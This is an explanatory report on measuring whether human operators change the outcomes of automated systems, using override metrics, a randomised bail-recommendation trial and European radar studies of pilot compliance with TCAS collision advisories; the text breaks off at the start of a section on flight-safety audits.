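# Measuring whether human operators change outcomes in automated systems: aviation, nuclear power, finance and public services

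## What counts as changing an outcome, and four ways to measure it

Human oversight of an automated system means that a machine recommends or carries out an action and a person can refuse it, stop it or do something else instead. Airline pilots oversee autopilots, and crews in nuclear control rooms oversee automatic safety equipment. Loan officers, traders, child-protection caseworkers and teachers have a related job when they see a computer's score or recommendation before making a decision. All of these people are operators, meaning that they supervise an automated system or make decisions with its output.

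The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report in *Humans in the Loop* that by 2022 the researcher Ben Green had compiled more than forty policies prescribing human oversight of algorithms in government. They define a "human in the loop" as an individual involved in a particular algorithmic decision, and they deliberately include people who cannot achieve what the regulator put them there to do. An operator can therefore satisfy the rule without changing the outcome.

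The obvious measure, how often operators overrule the system, doesn't show whether they make outcomes better or worse. An operator who removes most of the system's errors can have the same count as one who nearly doubles them.

### Default, override and authority

An email account with a spam filter is a simple example of an automated system with a human operator. The filter decides whether each message is junk, and the owner of the account is the operator. The default is what happens if she does nothing, which here means the message stays where the filter put it. An override is a decision or action of hers that departs from what the system recommends or is doing, such as moving an invitation out of the junk folder. Authority is her power to change what the system does, whether or not she uses it. She has it if she can open the junk folder and move messages out, but not if her employer's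 server deletes suspected spam before it reaches her, even if company policy says she has it.

An operator's authority has a formal and a practical side. On the formal side, *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, defines override authority as the right to refuse, modify or replace an output. On the practical side, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) warns of "pseudo-options", where a stop button does not work or the workplace routinely ignores the operator's actions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that an operator with permission, skill and willingness to act may still find that no intervention is feasible in the time available or without unacceptable drawbacks.

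Evaluators need to specify the default, meaning what happens if the operator does nothing, as carefully as the operator's authority, because it determines whether inaction looks like an override or acceptance. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, compare two versions of a weapon system that classifies objects as targets. In one, the attack goes ahead only if the operator authorises it; in the other, it goes ahead unless the operator aborts it. If the operator is asleep when the system recommends an attack, the first version does not attack and its log appears to show an override, while the second attacks and its log appears to show acceptance. The override rates would differ enormously even though the operator's contribution was identical.

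### Four questions

A measure of the operator's influence can answer one of four questions:

1. Does the operator have the authority to intervene?
2. Does the operator use it?
3. Does the operator use it correctly?
4. Does the result differ from the counterfactual, that is, from what would have happened in the same case without the operator's action?

An inspector can settle the first by trying the controls and reading the staff rules, without any data on cases. The second requires a log, and is usually measured by the override rate or, where a system issues instructions, the compliance rate, which is the share of instructions that operators carry out as specified. A pilot who follows an instruction late or only in part has not complied, but may not have meant to overrule it, so noncompliance does not always mean an override. The third requires knowing the right answer in each case. The fourth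 requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

A yes to an earlier question does not guarantee a yes to a later one. Douer and Meyer point out that an operator may have the authority to override every decision and still have only a minor effect on the distribution of outcomes. Even a correct override can leave the result unchanged, as when the owner of the email account rescues the invitation but the friend who sent it would have telephoned anyway.

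In research on how people use AI advice, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes how often people adopt the advice, whether they adopt it when they should, and whether person and machine together do better than the person alone. The last comparison shows whether the machine helps the person. To learn whether the operator makes a difference, one has to compare the pair with the machine alone, and the two comparisons can give different results on the same data.

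### The two-by-two table

For yes-or-no decisions, four cells hold everything needed for the second and third questions and, on one assumption, the fourth.

| | System wrong | System right |
|---|---|---|
| Operator overrides | *a*: error caught | *b*: correct output spoiled |
| Operator accepts | *c*: error missed | *d*: correct output left alone |

Let *N* = *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* be the number of cases in which the operator could have overridden. Then:

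- override rate = (*a* + *b*) / *N*
- override precision = *a* / (*a* + *b*), the share of overrides in which the operator was right and the system wrong
- catch rate = *a* / (*a* + *c*), the share of the system's errors that the operator corrected
- net effect = *a* − *b*, the errors corrected minus the correct outputs spoiled

Several of these quantities have other names in the literature. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls cell *c* over-reliance and cell *b* under-reliance. The "agreement fraction" in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) is one minus the override rate. *UserHarness* (2026) defines override precision in much the same way, but there an AI model does the overruling.

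Without the operator, all *a* + *c* of the system's errors would stand. With her, *c* + *b* errors remain, the *c* she missed and the *b* she introduced. Her net effect is the difference, *a* − *b* fewer errors. This assumes that the system's output would have taken effect had she left it alone, and that her decision takes effect when she intervenes. If a later check would have caught an error she corrected, *a* − *b* overstates her effect.

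If an operator makes *K* overrides with precision *P* (the share that are right), the net effect is *K* × (2*P* − 1). She therefore reduces the number of errors only if more than half of her overrides are right. The formula applies to yes-or-no decisions, because reversing a wrong answer always produces the right one. When there are more than two possible answers, an operator can replace one mistake with another.

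Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. Three operators supervise it in turn, on the same cases.

| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Errors caught (*a*) | 40 | 3 | 0 |
| Correct outputs spoiled (*b*) | 10 | 47 | 0 |
| Errors missed (*c*) | 10 | 47 | 50 |
| Errors left (*b* + *c*) | 20 | 94 | 50 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 0% |
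| Override precision | 80% | 6% | undefined |
| Catch rate | 80% | 6% | 0% |
| Net effect | +30 | −44 | 0 |

A and B have the same override rate, but B leaves almost five times as many errors. B also does worse than C, whose presence makes no difference. B's choice of cases to override is little better than random, since 50 cases picked at random from the 1,000 would include 2.5 errors on average, and B's 50 included 3. Ranking the three by override rate would put A and B level and C last.

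Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to monitoring an AI system, explains how this can happen. It distinguishes between sensitivity, which is how well an observer tells a signal from noise, and the criterion, which is how readily the observer acts. Here the signal is an error by the system. A overrides 80% of the wrong outputs and 1.1% of the right ones, while B overrides 6% and 4.9%. In the simplest version of the theory, which assumes two normal distributions of equal spread, A's sensitivity is about 3.1 standard deviations and B's is about 0.1. An override rate depends on sensitivity, the criterion and how many errors the system makes.

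Counting every error as equal is a simplification, since missing a fire is worse than evacuating a building for nothing. B's overrides would do as much good as harm if catching an error mattered about sixteen times as much as spoiling a correct output (47 divided by 3), which is not an absurd ratio in some fields. The weights for the two kinds of error have to come from outside the table.

Douer and Meyer instead measure influence without reference to right answers. In the simple case where the operator sees the system's output *Y* and then chooses the final action *Z*, their measure is H(*Z*|*Y*) / H(*Z*). H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, and H(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about the final action that remains once the system's output is known. The ratio is 0 if the output fully determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of it. In the illustration,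 if the system answers yes in half of the cases and overrides fall evenly on both answers, A and B both score 0.29 and C scores 0. An operator who tossed a coin in every case would score 1. The ratio counts harmful influence as much as useful influence. This is not a defect in a measure of causal responsibility, which is what Douer and Meyer intended, but it means that a high score is not evidence that the operator makes good decisions.

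### Why low and high override rates are both ambiguous

A low override rate has at least three explanations. The system may be accurate. If it erred once in 1,000 cases, a perfect operator would override it once. The operator may instead be inattentive, or she may have checked each output and agreed with it. If she also agreed with the errors, her log would be identical to operator C's.

The inattentive case is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition that describes people using the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The habit is hard to spot from outside because, when the system is good, accepting its output unchecked is usually correct.

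It may also be hard for the operators themselves to spot. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the researchers planted a silent defect in the agent's code, one that broke a less obvious requirement but passed the visible checks. Seeded cases like these make a catch rate measurable because the right answer is known. Participants resolved the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, a catch rate of 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

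Activity was also a poor guide to whether participants resolved the defect. They spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded, 10.8 minutes on average against 5.8, but spent more of that time not typing, and neither keystroke rate nor cursor movement distinguished success from failure. The 39% figure is a weak basis for generalizing, since it comes from a laboratory and mostly from programmers of intermediate skill. Catch rates also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, which suggests that a catch rate depends as much on the errors as on the person looking for them.

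Experimenters can separate independent agreement from deference by asking people for an answer, showing them the machine's advice, then asking again. *Knowing About Knowing* reports a "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also sorts these cases by whether the advice was right, which separates people who abandon a correct answer for wrong advice from those who abandon a wrong answer for correct advice. Few workplaces record a first answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists two easier remedies: requiring a documented reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

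High override rates are also hard to interpret. They may come from a poor system with an alert operator, a good system with an operator who distrusts it, or overrides that barely change the decision. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording joint work by people and AI agents, gives the example of an insurance reviewer who edits the system's explanation of a coverage decision but keeps the decision itself. The protocol logs this "refining" override separately from a "substituting" one, which replaces a wrong decision. A plain count would combine the two, although only the second affects who gets paid. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) calls for reviews of individual cases alongside correction rates, because a high rate is not in itself a sign of desirable oversight.

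### Outcomes that nobody observes

To fill in the two-by-two table, someone has to know whether the system was right in every case, including those in which the operator did something else, and often nobody can know this. If the owner of the email account never opens her junk folder, she will not find out which messages she lost. People see results only for the option chosen, a problem of selective outcomes that the technical literature calls "selective labels". *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the standard examples of a lender, which observes repayment only on the loans it makes, and an employer, which observes the performance only of the candidates it hires.

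*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through the example of bail decisions. If a judge releases someone whom the tool would have detained, the person's later conduct gives some evidence about who was right. If the judge detains someone whom the tool would have released, nobody can observe how that person would have behaved if released, so nobody can tell whether the case belongs in cell *a* or cell *b* of the table. An analyst can therefore score only the lenient overrides. Comparing detained people with similar people who were released may not solve this. A judge may act on information that the algorithm never received, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, so two defendants with similar files may have looked different in court.

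Randomisation avoids part of this problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether to require cash bail or release the arrested person on a signature. Scores from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment are used to recommend one or the other. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the tool's output.

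The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 24.5% of the 948 cases where the judge saw it and 30.1% of the 943 cases where the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points; the judge would have agreed with it about 70% of the time without seeing it. An ordinary court log would show roughly 75% acceptance, but not that most of it was independent agreement.

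The difference in judges' error rates with and without the recommendations was indistinguishable from zero. The analysts counted a decision as wrong if the judge released someone who then missed a court date or offended, or required cash bail from someone who would have done neither if released. The second kind of error can't be observed, because no one knows how a person given cash bail would have behaved if released. But the share of people wrongly given cash bail equals the share who would behave if released, minus the share whom the judge released and who did behave. The first of these shares is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same on average with and without the recommendation, as long as the recommendation affects the arrested person's conduct only through the judge's decision. It therefore cancels out when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's, so the analysts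 could estimate the difference without knowing either rate.

Measuring the operator's effect requires comparing the judge with the tool alone. No case in the trial was decided by the tool alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only compute upper and lower bounds for this comparison. The bounds were tight enough to show that the judge made fewer errors overall than the tool would have made, both for missed court dates and for new violent offences. The tool tended to demand cash bail from people who would have kept out of trouble. An override rate of 24.5% could not have established this, because a judge could override the tool that often and still make more errors than the tool would have made alone.

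### Influence without an override

An operator can also change outcomes before there is anything to override. When the owner of the email account adds a friend's address to her list of safe senders, the invitations arrive in the inbox from then on. Her override rate falls even though her influence has grown. Sterz and colleagues count adjusting a system's parameters as part of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting single outputs in real time from "systemic" interventions such as retraining, which alter many later outputs at once.

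How much human influence we see depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. Crootof and colleagues use the example of a lift. If the task is to move the car up and down, the lift has had no operator since the attendants left. But if the task includes deciding when to call the lift and where to go, the passenger makes most of the decisions and the machinery carries them out.

The same holds when operators manipulate the inputs. An operator who knows which entries raise a score can choose those entries and then accept the score, leaving a record of perfect agreement. The counterfactual for measuring this influence must be the output the system would have produced with the original inputs and settings. A log that begins with the recommendation does not contain that output.

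## Collision warnings: whether pilots follow them, and what happens when they do not

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns airline pilots when another aircraft threatens to collide with theirs. Occasionally it instructs them to climb or descend, and they have a few seconds to comply. Ground radar stations pick up both the warning and the aircraft's movement afterwards, so researchers can measure compliance on real flights without relying on what pilots remember or choose to report.

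### What the system asks of the pilot

TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, the radio units that report an aircraft's altitude. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), joint guidance from the airlines' trade association and the European air traffic agency, describes two stages of warning. The first is a traffic advisory, announced as "Traffic, traffic", which helps the pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare to act. If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory (an "advisory" from here on), which instructs them to change or limit their vertical speed. The instruction may be to climb or descend, normally at 1,500 feet per minute, or to level off, but it is never to turn.

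If both aircraft have equipment that issues these advisories, the two units coordinate over a data link to send one aircraft up and the other down. TCAS reassesses the threat every second and may strengthen, weaken or reverse its advice.

The system's designers assumed that a pilot starts to respond to the first advisory within 5 seconds and accelerates at 0.25g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, until the aircraft reaches the required vertical speed. For most later advisories in the same encounter, they assumed a response within 2.5 seconds.

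A pilot may decline to follow a collision advisory if doing so would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take precedence over the advisory. The advisory takes precedence over a controller's contrary instruction and over the sight of another aircraft, which may not be the one that triggered it.

On most aircraft TCAS is not connected to the autopilot, so the aircraft stays on its present flight path unless the pilot acts on the advisory. A pilot who does nothing therefore overrides the system, even if he didn't intend to, whereas a user who does nothing about a spam filter accepts its decision. The radar track is the same whether the pilot judged the advisory mistaken or froze in surprise.

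The formula for net effect doesn't apply to TCAS advisories, because an advisory has no effect unless the pilot acts on it.

### What European radar recorded

The most detailed evidence comes from *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a EUROCONTROL study of a year of radar recordings from the busy airspace over western and central Europe. The recordings cover over nine million flight hours and contain 1,256 first advisories, fewer than one per 7,000 hours. The study examined only the 1,176 that lasted at least 8 seconds, because a shorter one may end before the pilot can respond.

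The study scores the same events in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the advisory with fixed thresholds. For example, a pilot told to climb at 1,500 ft/min must exceed 1,200 ft/min to count as following the advisory. Method A could score 1,032 of the advisories. It couldn't score the other 144 because they prohibited certain vertical speeds and the radar messages didn't include which ones.

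By this method, pilots followed 38% of advisories correctly. They responded too weakly to 24%, too strongly to 5%, and in the opposite direction to 34%. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal by the international associations of airline pilots (IFALPA) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA), repeated the 34% figure as the share that "even manoeuvred in the opposite direction".

Method A can't show that, because it classifies an aircraft by the direction it is moving after 8 seconds, whether or not the pilot has changed anything. An aircraft that is descending when TCAS issues a climb instruction, and is still descending 8 seconds later, counts as opposite even if the pilot has already halved the rate of descent.

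### Allowing for reaction time

After experts raised this problem, the analysts added Method B, which asks how far a pilot could have got in the time available. It allows 5 seconds to react and then assumes an acceleration of 0.25g, which changes vertical speed by 482.61 ft/min every second. At the 8-second mark the pilot has had 3 seconds of acceleration. For an advisory to climb, the study's annex gives:

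achievable rate = starting rate + (3 × 482.61) − 300

The 300 is again a tolerance, this time for errors in the radar data. The target is the achievable rate or 1,200 ft/min, whichever is lower.

In an invented example, an aircraft is descending at 1,000 ft/min when TCAS issues a climb advisory. After 8 seconds, the achievable rate is −1,000 + 1,448 − 300 = 148 ft/min, so a pilot climbing faster than that is following the advisory. By 12 seconds, the pilot has had 7 seconds of acceleration and the formula gives 2,078 ft/min, so the ordinary target of 1,200 ft/min applies. Five pilots starting from this position might score as follows.

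| Vertical speed after 8 seconds (ft/min) | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing at 1,300 | Followed | Following |
| Climbing at 300 | Too weak | Following |
| Descending at 500 | Opposite | Weak response |
| Descending at 900 | Opposite | No response |
| Descending at 1,400 | Opposite | Opposite |

Method B records "no response" if the vertical speed is within 300 ft/min of its starting value, and "opposite" only if the pilot has changed it by more than that in the wrong direction. Only the last of the five did so.

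The arithmetic also shows a flaw in Method A. The designers' model pilot increases his vertical speed by 1,448 ft/min in the first 8 seconds. If he starts from a descent of more than about 250 ft/min, he can't reach a climb of 1,200 ft/min in that time, so Method A fails him even though he flies exactly as the designers assumed. Of the 148 advisories to climb, 53 went to aircraft that were descending.

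In Method B's main results, pilots followed 55% of advisories, responded weakly to 31%, did not respond to 9%, did the opposite in 1% and responded excessively to 4%. These results cover 894 advisories, fewer than Method A's, apparently because they exclude level-off advisories that lasted less than 16 seconds. However, the study's breakdown by country of registration applies Method B to 1,029 advisories, which is all of Method A's 1,032 except three that told pilots to maintain their vertical speed. Adding up that breakdown allows the two methods to be compared on the same events.

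| Response after 8 seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 388 (38%) | 561 (55%) |
| Too weak | 247 (24%) | 318 (31%) |
| No response | no such class | 94 (9%) |
| Opposite | 348 (34%) | 10 (1%) |
| Excessive | 46 (4%) | 46 (4%) |

For the same flights, the number of opposite responses falls from 348 under Method A to 10 under Method B. The override rate therefore depends on what counts as an override. It is 62% if it includes everything short of full compliance under Method A, and 10% if it includes only the "no response" and "opposite" classes under Method B. The second figure is closer to the meaning of "override", since a pilot who responds weakly still accepts the advice, but it combines refusals with failures to notice or react.

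The overall results are still worrying under Method B. Most of the improvement comes from level-off advisories, which made up 65% of the 1,176. When TCAS told pilots to climb or descend, only 30% and 34% respectively were following after 8 seconds. Pilots in level flight followed least often. Of the 38 told to climb or descend, 2 followed and 24 showed no measurable response. The study didn't investigate why.

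Measured by Method B, airline crews followed 59% of advisories, while business aircraft crews followed 40%. Most differences between aircraft types were too small, or based on too few cases, to support strong conclusions.

Radar also limits the precision of both methods. It updates every 4 seconds and the advisory messages have no time stamp, so an advisory may have begun up to 4 seconds before it first appears in the data. In that time, the standard response changes vertical speed by over 1,900 ft/min, far more than the 300 ft/min tolerance. The tracking software adds a further lag. Michalski and Drozdowski suggest that onboard recordings could settle which method is better, but say these are not generally available for logistic, commercial and legal reasons. SKYbrary, an online aviation-safety reference, still presented this study's figures in *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA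 Using Radar Data* when it last revised that page in March 2025.

Some pilots receive no resolution advisory because TCAS is on a limited setting or not working. A cockpit switch can limit TCAS to traffic advisories, a setting intended for certain equipment failures. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, 0.6% used this setting for at least 5 minutes at higher altitudes, and TCAS was not working on 1.4%. The analysts thought the setting was mostly used by mistake. These problems do not lower the compliance rate, which counts only responses to resolution advisories that were issued.

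### How far apart the aircraft passed

A compliance rate doesn't show whether following the advice made the flight safer, and neither does the end of the warning. Among pilots told to climb, the advisory had ended by 12 seconds for 16 of the 44 who were following it (36%) and 13 of the 35 who had not responded (37%). TCAS cancels an advisory when the aircraft begin to move apart or will pass with enough horizontal distance between them, and a climb has little effect on either.

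The study therefore looked at vertical miss distance, the difference in altitude when the two aircraft are closest. It included only encounters in which they passed within 1,000 ft vertically and one nautical mile horizontally, and the aircraft received a single advisory. That left 87 cases. The table gives the mean distance for each of Method A's categories, with the number of cases in brackets.

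| Advisory | Followed | Too weak | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 643 ft (1) | 331 ft (11) | 268 ft (8) |
| Descend | 407 ft (4) | 295 ft (12) | 60 ft (2) |
| Level off, upward | 688 ft (17) | 565 ft (3) | 637 ft (13) |
| Level off, downward | 615 ft (6) | 836 ft (3) | 872 ft (7) |

In the first two rows, pilots who followed the advice passed at greater distances. The closest encounter in the table, at 24 ft, was one in which the pilot had not responded adequately to an advisory to climb. But those two rows include only five correct responses, and the groups already differed before the pilots responded. Aircraft scored as opposite under Method A were often already heading the wrong way when the advisory came, so they might have passed closer even with equally quick pilots.

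In the bottom row, the pilots who apparently did the opposite of what the TCAS advisory required passed the other aircraft at the greatest distance. A "downward" level-off advisory typically goes to an aircraft that is climbing towards its assigned altitude, with another aircraft 1,000 ft above that altitude. TCAS has no information that the pilot intends to stop climbing, so it projects the current climb forward and issues an advisory to level off immediately.

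These aircraft were climbing at over 2,100 ft/min on average. Even with a textbook response, an aircraft climbing that fast would still be climbing at about 650 ft/min 8 seconds after the advisory, so Method A could count the response as opposite. The share of opposite responses to these advisories fell from 42% at 8 seconds to 22% at 12 seconds and 14% at 16 seconds, as one would expect if most of the pilots were late rather than disobedient. In one case the pilot levelled off more than 20 seconds after the advisory and passed 952 ft from the other aircraft.

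Even under Method B, which finds no opposite responses in this group, the eight weak responders still passed farther apart on average (855 ft) than the seven who followed (667 ft). Michalski and Drozdowski point out that the aircraft may be closest long after a level-off advisory, so the distance may be unrelated to the pilot's response.

The study kept only distances under 1,000 ft, which may also have contributed. A pilot who levels off promptly could stop 300 ft below his assigned altitude and pass 1,300 ft beneath the other aircraft, so the study would exclude him. It would include a pilot who responds late and stops at his assigned altitude, just under 1,000 ft from the other aircraft. Excluding the best results of prompt pilots would make prompt responses look less effective than they are.

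According to a footnote in the study, a full safety assessment would need an estimate of how far apart the same aircraft would have passed without TCAS, which was beyond the study's scope. Such an estimate is hard to make because it depends on what the pilots would have done. The advisory made little difference if the climbing pilot would have stopped at his assigned altitude anyway, but it may have prevented a collision if he was about to climb through it. The estimate also depends on the other aircraft's movements.

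The study's summary nevertheless says the distances confirm that compliance brings safety benefits, while its conclusions say the study is "not well placed to determine directly" whether poor responses degrade safety. The second statement fits the data better. The case for TCAS rests on other evidence, including simulations. IATA and EUROCONTROL give an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and call the pilot's response the most important single influence on its performance.

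### Why pilots don't follow

Pilots can explain their motives, which radar data can't show. EUROCONTROL and IATA ran a voluntary survey of pilots covering the five years to 2017, which drew 3,800 responses. *TCAS RA Survey*, SKYbrary's summary of the results, reports that about 36% of respondents had received a resolution advisory (RA), and about 15% of those had been involved in an event where the crew didn't follow one. Since some pilots had received several RAs, the analysts estimated that crews failed to follow about 11% of all RAs. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a leaflet about the survey, misreports the 15% of pilots as "15% of RAs".

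The survey's 11% is close to Method B's 10% for no response or an opposite response, but I would give the agreement little weight. The survey relied on volunteers' memories, and its question covered advisories that crews did not follow "either at all or not as commanded", which would include many of the weak responses in Method B.

The most common reason given, in 45% of the events, was that the pilots had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it by eye. Another 15% of the advisories ended before the pilots could respond, and about 11% came too close to the ground. The analysts judged that around 38% of the failures to follow advisories might have been legitimate: 14% because following would have conflicted with the aircraft's safety, and 24% because the advisories were very short, false or involved closely spaced runways.

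This is the closest the evidence comes to measuring override precision, but the analysts checked pilots' stated reasons against the rules, which doesn't show whether each override was the right decision. A pilot who avoided the other aircraft by eye and passed safely broke the rules, even if the advisory was unnecessary, and a pilot with a permitted reason may have misjudged the situation.

The rule against relying on sight makes sense because the crew may be watching the wrong aircraft or may not know about others nearby. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Not Followed* therefore rejects visual contact as an excuse. Since the pilot's eyes are, as the article notes, one of the last protections left if TCAS fails, a pilot who uses them in place of TCAS loses a layer of protection.

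Seeing the other aircraft also explains less of the non-compliance than the survey suggests. About 46% of the events pilots reported happened below 3,000 ft, where slower closing speeds make other aircraft easier to spot. In the radar study, only 27 of the 1,029 scored advisories came from below about 3,000 ft, and compliance was also poor higher up. Above about 29,000 ft, pilots responded correctly to 4 of 28 advisories to climb, as scored by Method A.

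Unnecessary advisories may be part of the explanation. Most aircraft that approach an assigned altitude quickly do stop there, so a level-off advisory usually warns pilots against flying past an altitude where they already know they will stop. Olszta and Olson, who analyzed 36,689 advisories from five areas around US airports, cite the mismatch between TCAS's criteria and normal, safe vertical separation as an example of why crews see some alerts as unnecessary.

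*Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) treats poor compliance as predictable when false alarms are common and pilots have their own preferences. It cites an earlier study in which 64% of responses were partial and 23% went the opposite way to the advisory. Its main objection is that TCAS calculates its advice for a pilot who always waits exactly 5 seconds and then accelerates at exactly 0.25g. If the real pilot is slower, an advisory that was right for the model pilot may be inadequate. Whether the system is right therefore depends partly on how the pilot responds, whereas the columns of the two-by-two table assume that it is right or wrong regardless of what the operator does.

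Reducing the number of unnecessary advisories is safer than letting pilots ignore those they judge unnecessary. A pilot can know that he intends to level off, but he can't know what the other pilot intends, and he has seconds to decide.

### When the controller says something else

The collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, in southern Germany, in 2002 is the clearest case against overriding TCAS when a controller contradicts it. According to *AIRHILT* (2025), a paper on a test system for detecting conflicts between aircraft, the accident exposed the danger of such contradictory instructions and reinforced the rule that the TCAS advisory takes precedence.

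A controller can create such a conflict while making a reasonable decision. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS bulletin 1* (July 2002) describes two aircraft approaching each other at the same altitude. The controller, busy with another problem, told one, a Boeing 737, to descend. A few seconds later, TCAS issued a descend advisory to the other, an ATR 72. Because TCAS coordinates its advisories between aircraft, the 737's crew would have been due an advisory to climb, the opposite of the controller's instruction.

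If one crew obeys TCAS and the other obeys the controller, both aircraft may climb or both may descend. This nearly caused a collision over Switzerland in June 2011. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that the crew of a Hahn Air business jet followed a controller's clearance to descend while TCAS was telling them to climb. They passed a German Wings airliner with a separation of 50 ft vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. Neither crew saw the other aircraft. Both of the jet's pilots were experienced managers, and investigators found no explanation for what they did.

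Overriding an advisory can also change the instructions that another crew receives. In November 2011 a Finnair Boeing 757 continued to descend despite an advisory to climb, and its crew reported having the other aircraft in sight throughout. The second crew had correctly begun to descend, so TCAS reversed their advisory to a climb. Measuring a pilot's effect on the outcome in such cases requires looking at both aircraft together, because the second aircraft's record alone would show one advisory followed and another issued, but not that the Finnair crew's override had made the second one necessary.

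### Making compliance the default

Airbus has tried to improve compliance by connecting TCAS to the autopilot. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* explains that a traffic advisory arms the function and a resolution advisory activates it. The autopilot then flies at a vertical speed 200 ft/min inside the range that TCAS allows. Pilots can let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, fly it by hand with guidance on their displays, or go back to the standard procedure.

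With the autopilot on, the aircraft now follows the advisory by default, even if the pilot freezes, and the pilot must act deliberately to override it. The defaults in the two versions of Douer and Meyer's weapon system differ in the same way. The pilot's task also changes, from carrying out the manoeuvre to checking that the autopilot does it properly and taking over if it doesn't.

Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by its A350 and A380 aircraft and found that crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of the situations where TCAS issued an advisory. Airbus takes this as evidence that crews trust the function. It may be, but a crew too surprised to act would also have left the autopilot on. The difference between this 91% and Method B's 55% does not show that compliance rose, because Method B measures how aircraft flew, not whether the autopilot stayed on. In some of the remaining 9% of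 situations, crews may have followed the advisory perfectly by hand. The figure also comes from the manufacturer, which gives the number of flights but not the number of advisories.

A better test would apply the same scoring to aircraft of one type with and without the function. When Airbus published its article, in about early 2022, slightly more than 30% of its A320-family and A330 aircraft had the function activated, so both groups existed. The radar study reports that A320-family aircraft followed 61% of warnings by Method B, but it doesn't separate aircraft with the function from those without it.

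A second Airbus function is designed to prevent resolution advisories. If a traffic advisory occurs when the aircraft is close to its target altitude, the autopilot approaches that altitude more slowly, so TCAS no longer predicts a collision. Pilots can do the same by hand. IATA and EUROCONTROL recommend climbing or descending at no more than 1,500 ft/min in the last 1,000 ft before the target altitude, where this is safe and practical.

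If such measures succeeded, they would lower the compliance rate even though pilots flew no worse. Suppose they eliminated every level-off advisory in the European data and changed nothing else. The remaining 270 advisories would all be instructions to climb or descend, of which pilots followed 85, so compliance by Method B would drop from 55% to 31%.

The same difficulty will arise with ACAS X, the family of systems designed to succeed TCAS. Its version for airliners replaces TCAS's fixed rules with a table of advice calculated from a probabilistic model of air traffic. The advisories will sound almost the same to pilots, and IATA and EUROCONTROL say that analysts should score them the same way, but the new system will issue them at different times and in different situations. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) adds that ACAS X can also track aircraft without relying on transponders,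 which some gliders and ultralights lack. A change in the compliance rate after the switch could therefore come from the pilots or from the mix of advisories they receive. To tell which, analysts would have to compare responses to the same kind of advisory in similar encounters.

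## Pilots' interventions on ordinary flights

Collision advisories are rare, and ground radar can record how each pilot responds to them. Most of what pilots do to keep a flight safe leaves less of a record. They steer around a storm, slow down behind another aircraft or work through a checklist when a pump fails. If these actions succeed, the flight lands normally and usually nobody writes anything down.

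Accident records don't show how often pilots prevent accidents, because investigators open a file only after something has gone wrong. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* (Kramer, Etherington and colleagues) cites statistics that list the flight crew as a cause in over 60% of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA study (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), cites analyses that find human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents. Neither percentage counts the accidents pilots prevented. For example, if human error contributed to four of the five accidents in some period, the share is 80% whether pilots prevented five other accidents or 5,000.

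Accidents are also too rare to show quickly whether a safety measure works. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, with one fatal accident per ten million operations, a measure's effect can take up to six years to appear in the statistics, by which time thousands of other things have also changed.

Airlines also use line operations safety audits, in which trained observers watch a sample of normal flights and note what the crew had to deal with and how they handled it. In flight-data monitoring, analysts search the readings stored by the aircraft's recorders for events such as excessive speed on the approach. This monitoring covers far more flights than the audits, but an observer can see what the crew was responding to.

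### Where the 20% comes from

The best-known audit figure is that crews manage aircraft malfunctions on 20% of normal flights. It comes from PARC/CAST (2013), a working group of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the aviation industry that studied flight deck automation. The LOSA Collaborative gave the group the combined results of audits of 9,155 flights worldwide.

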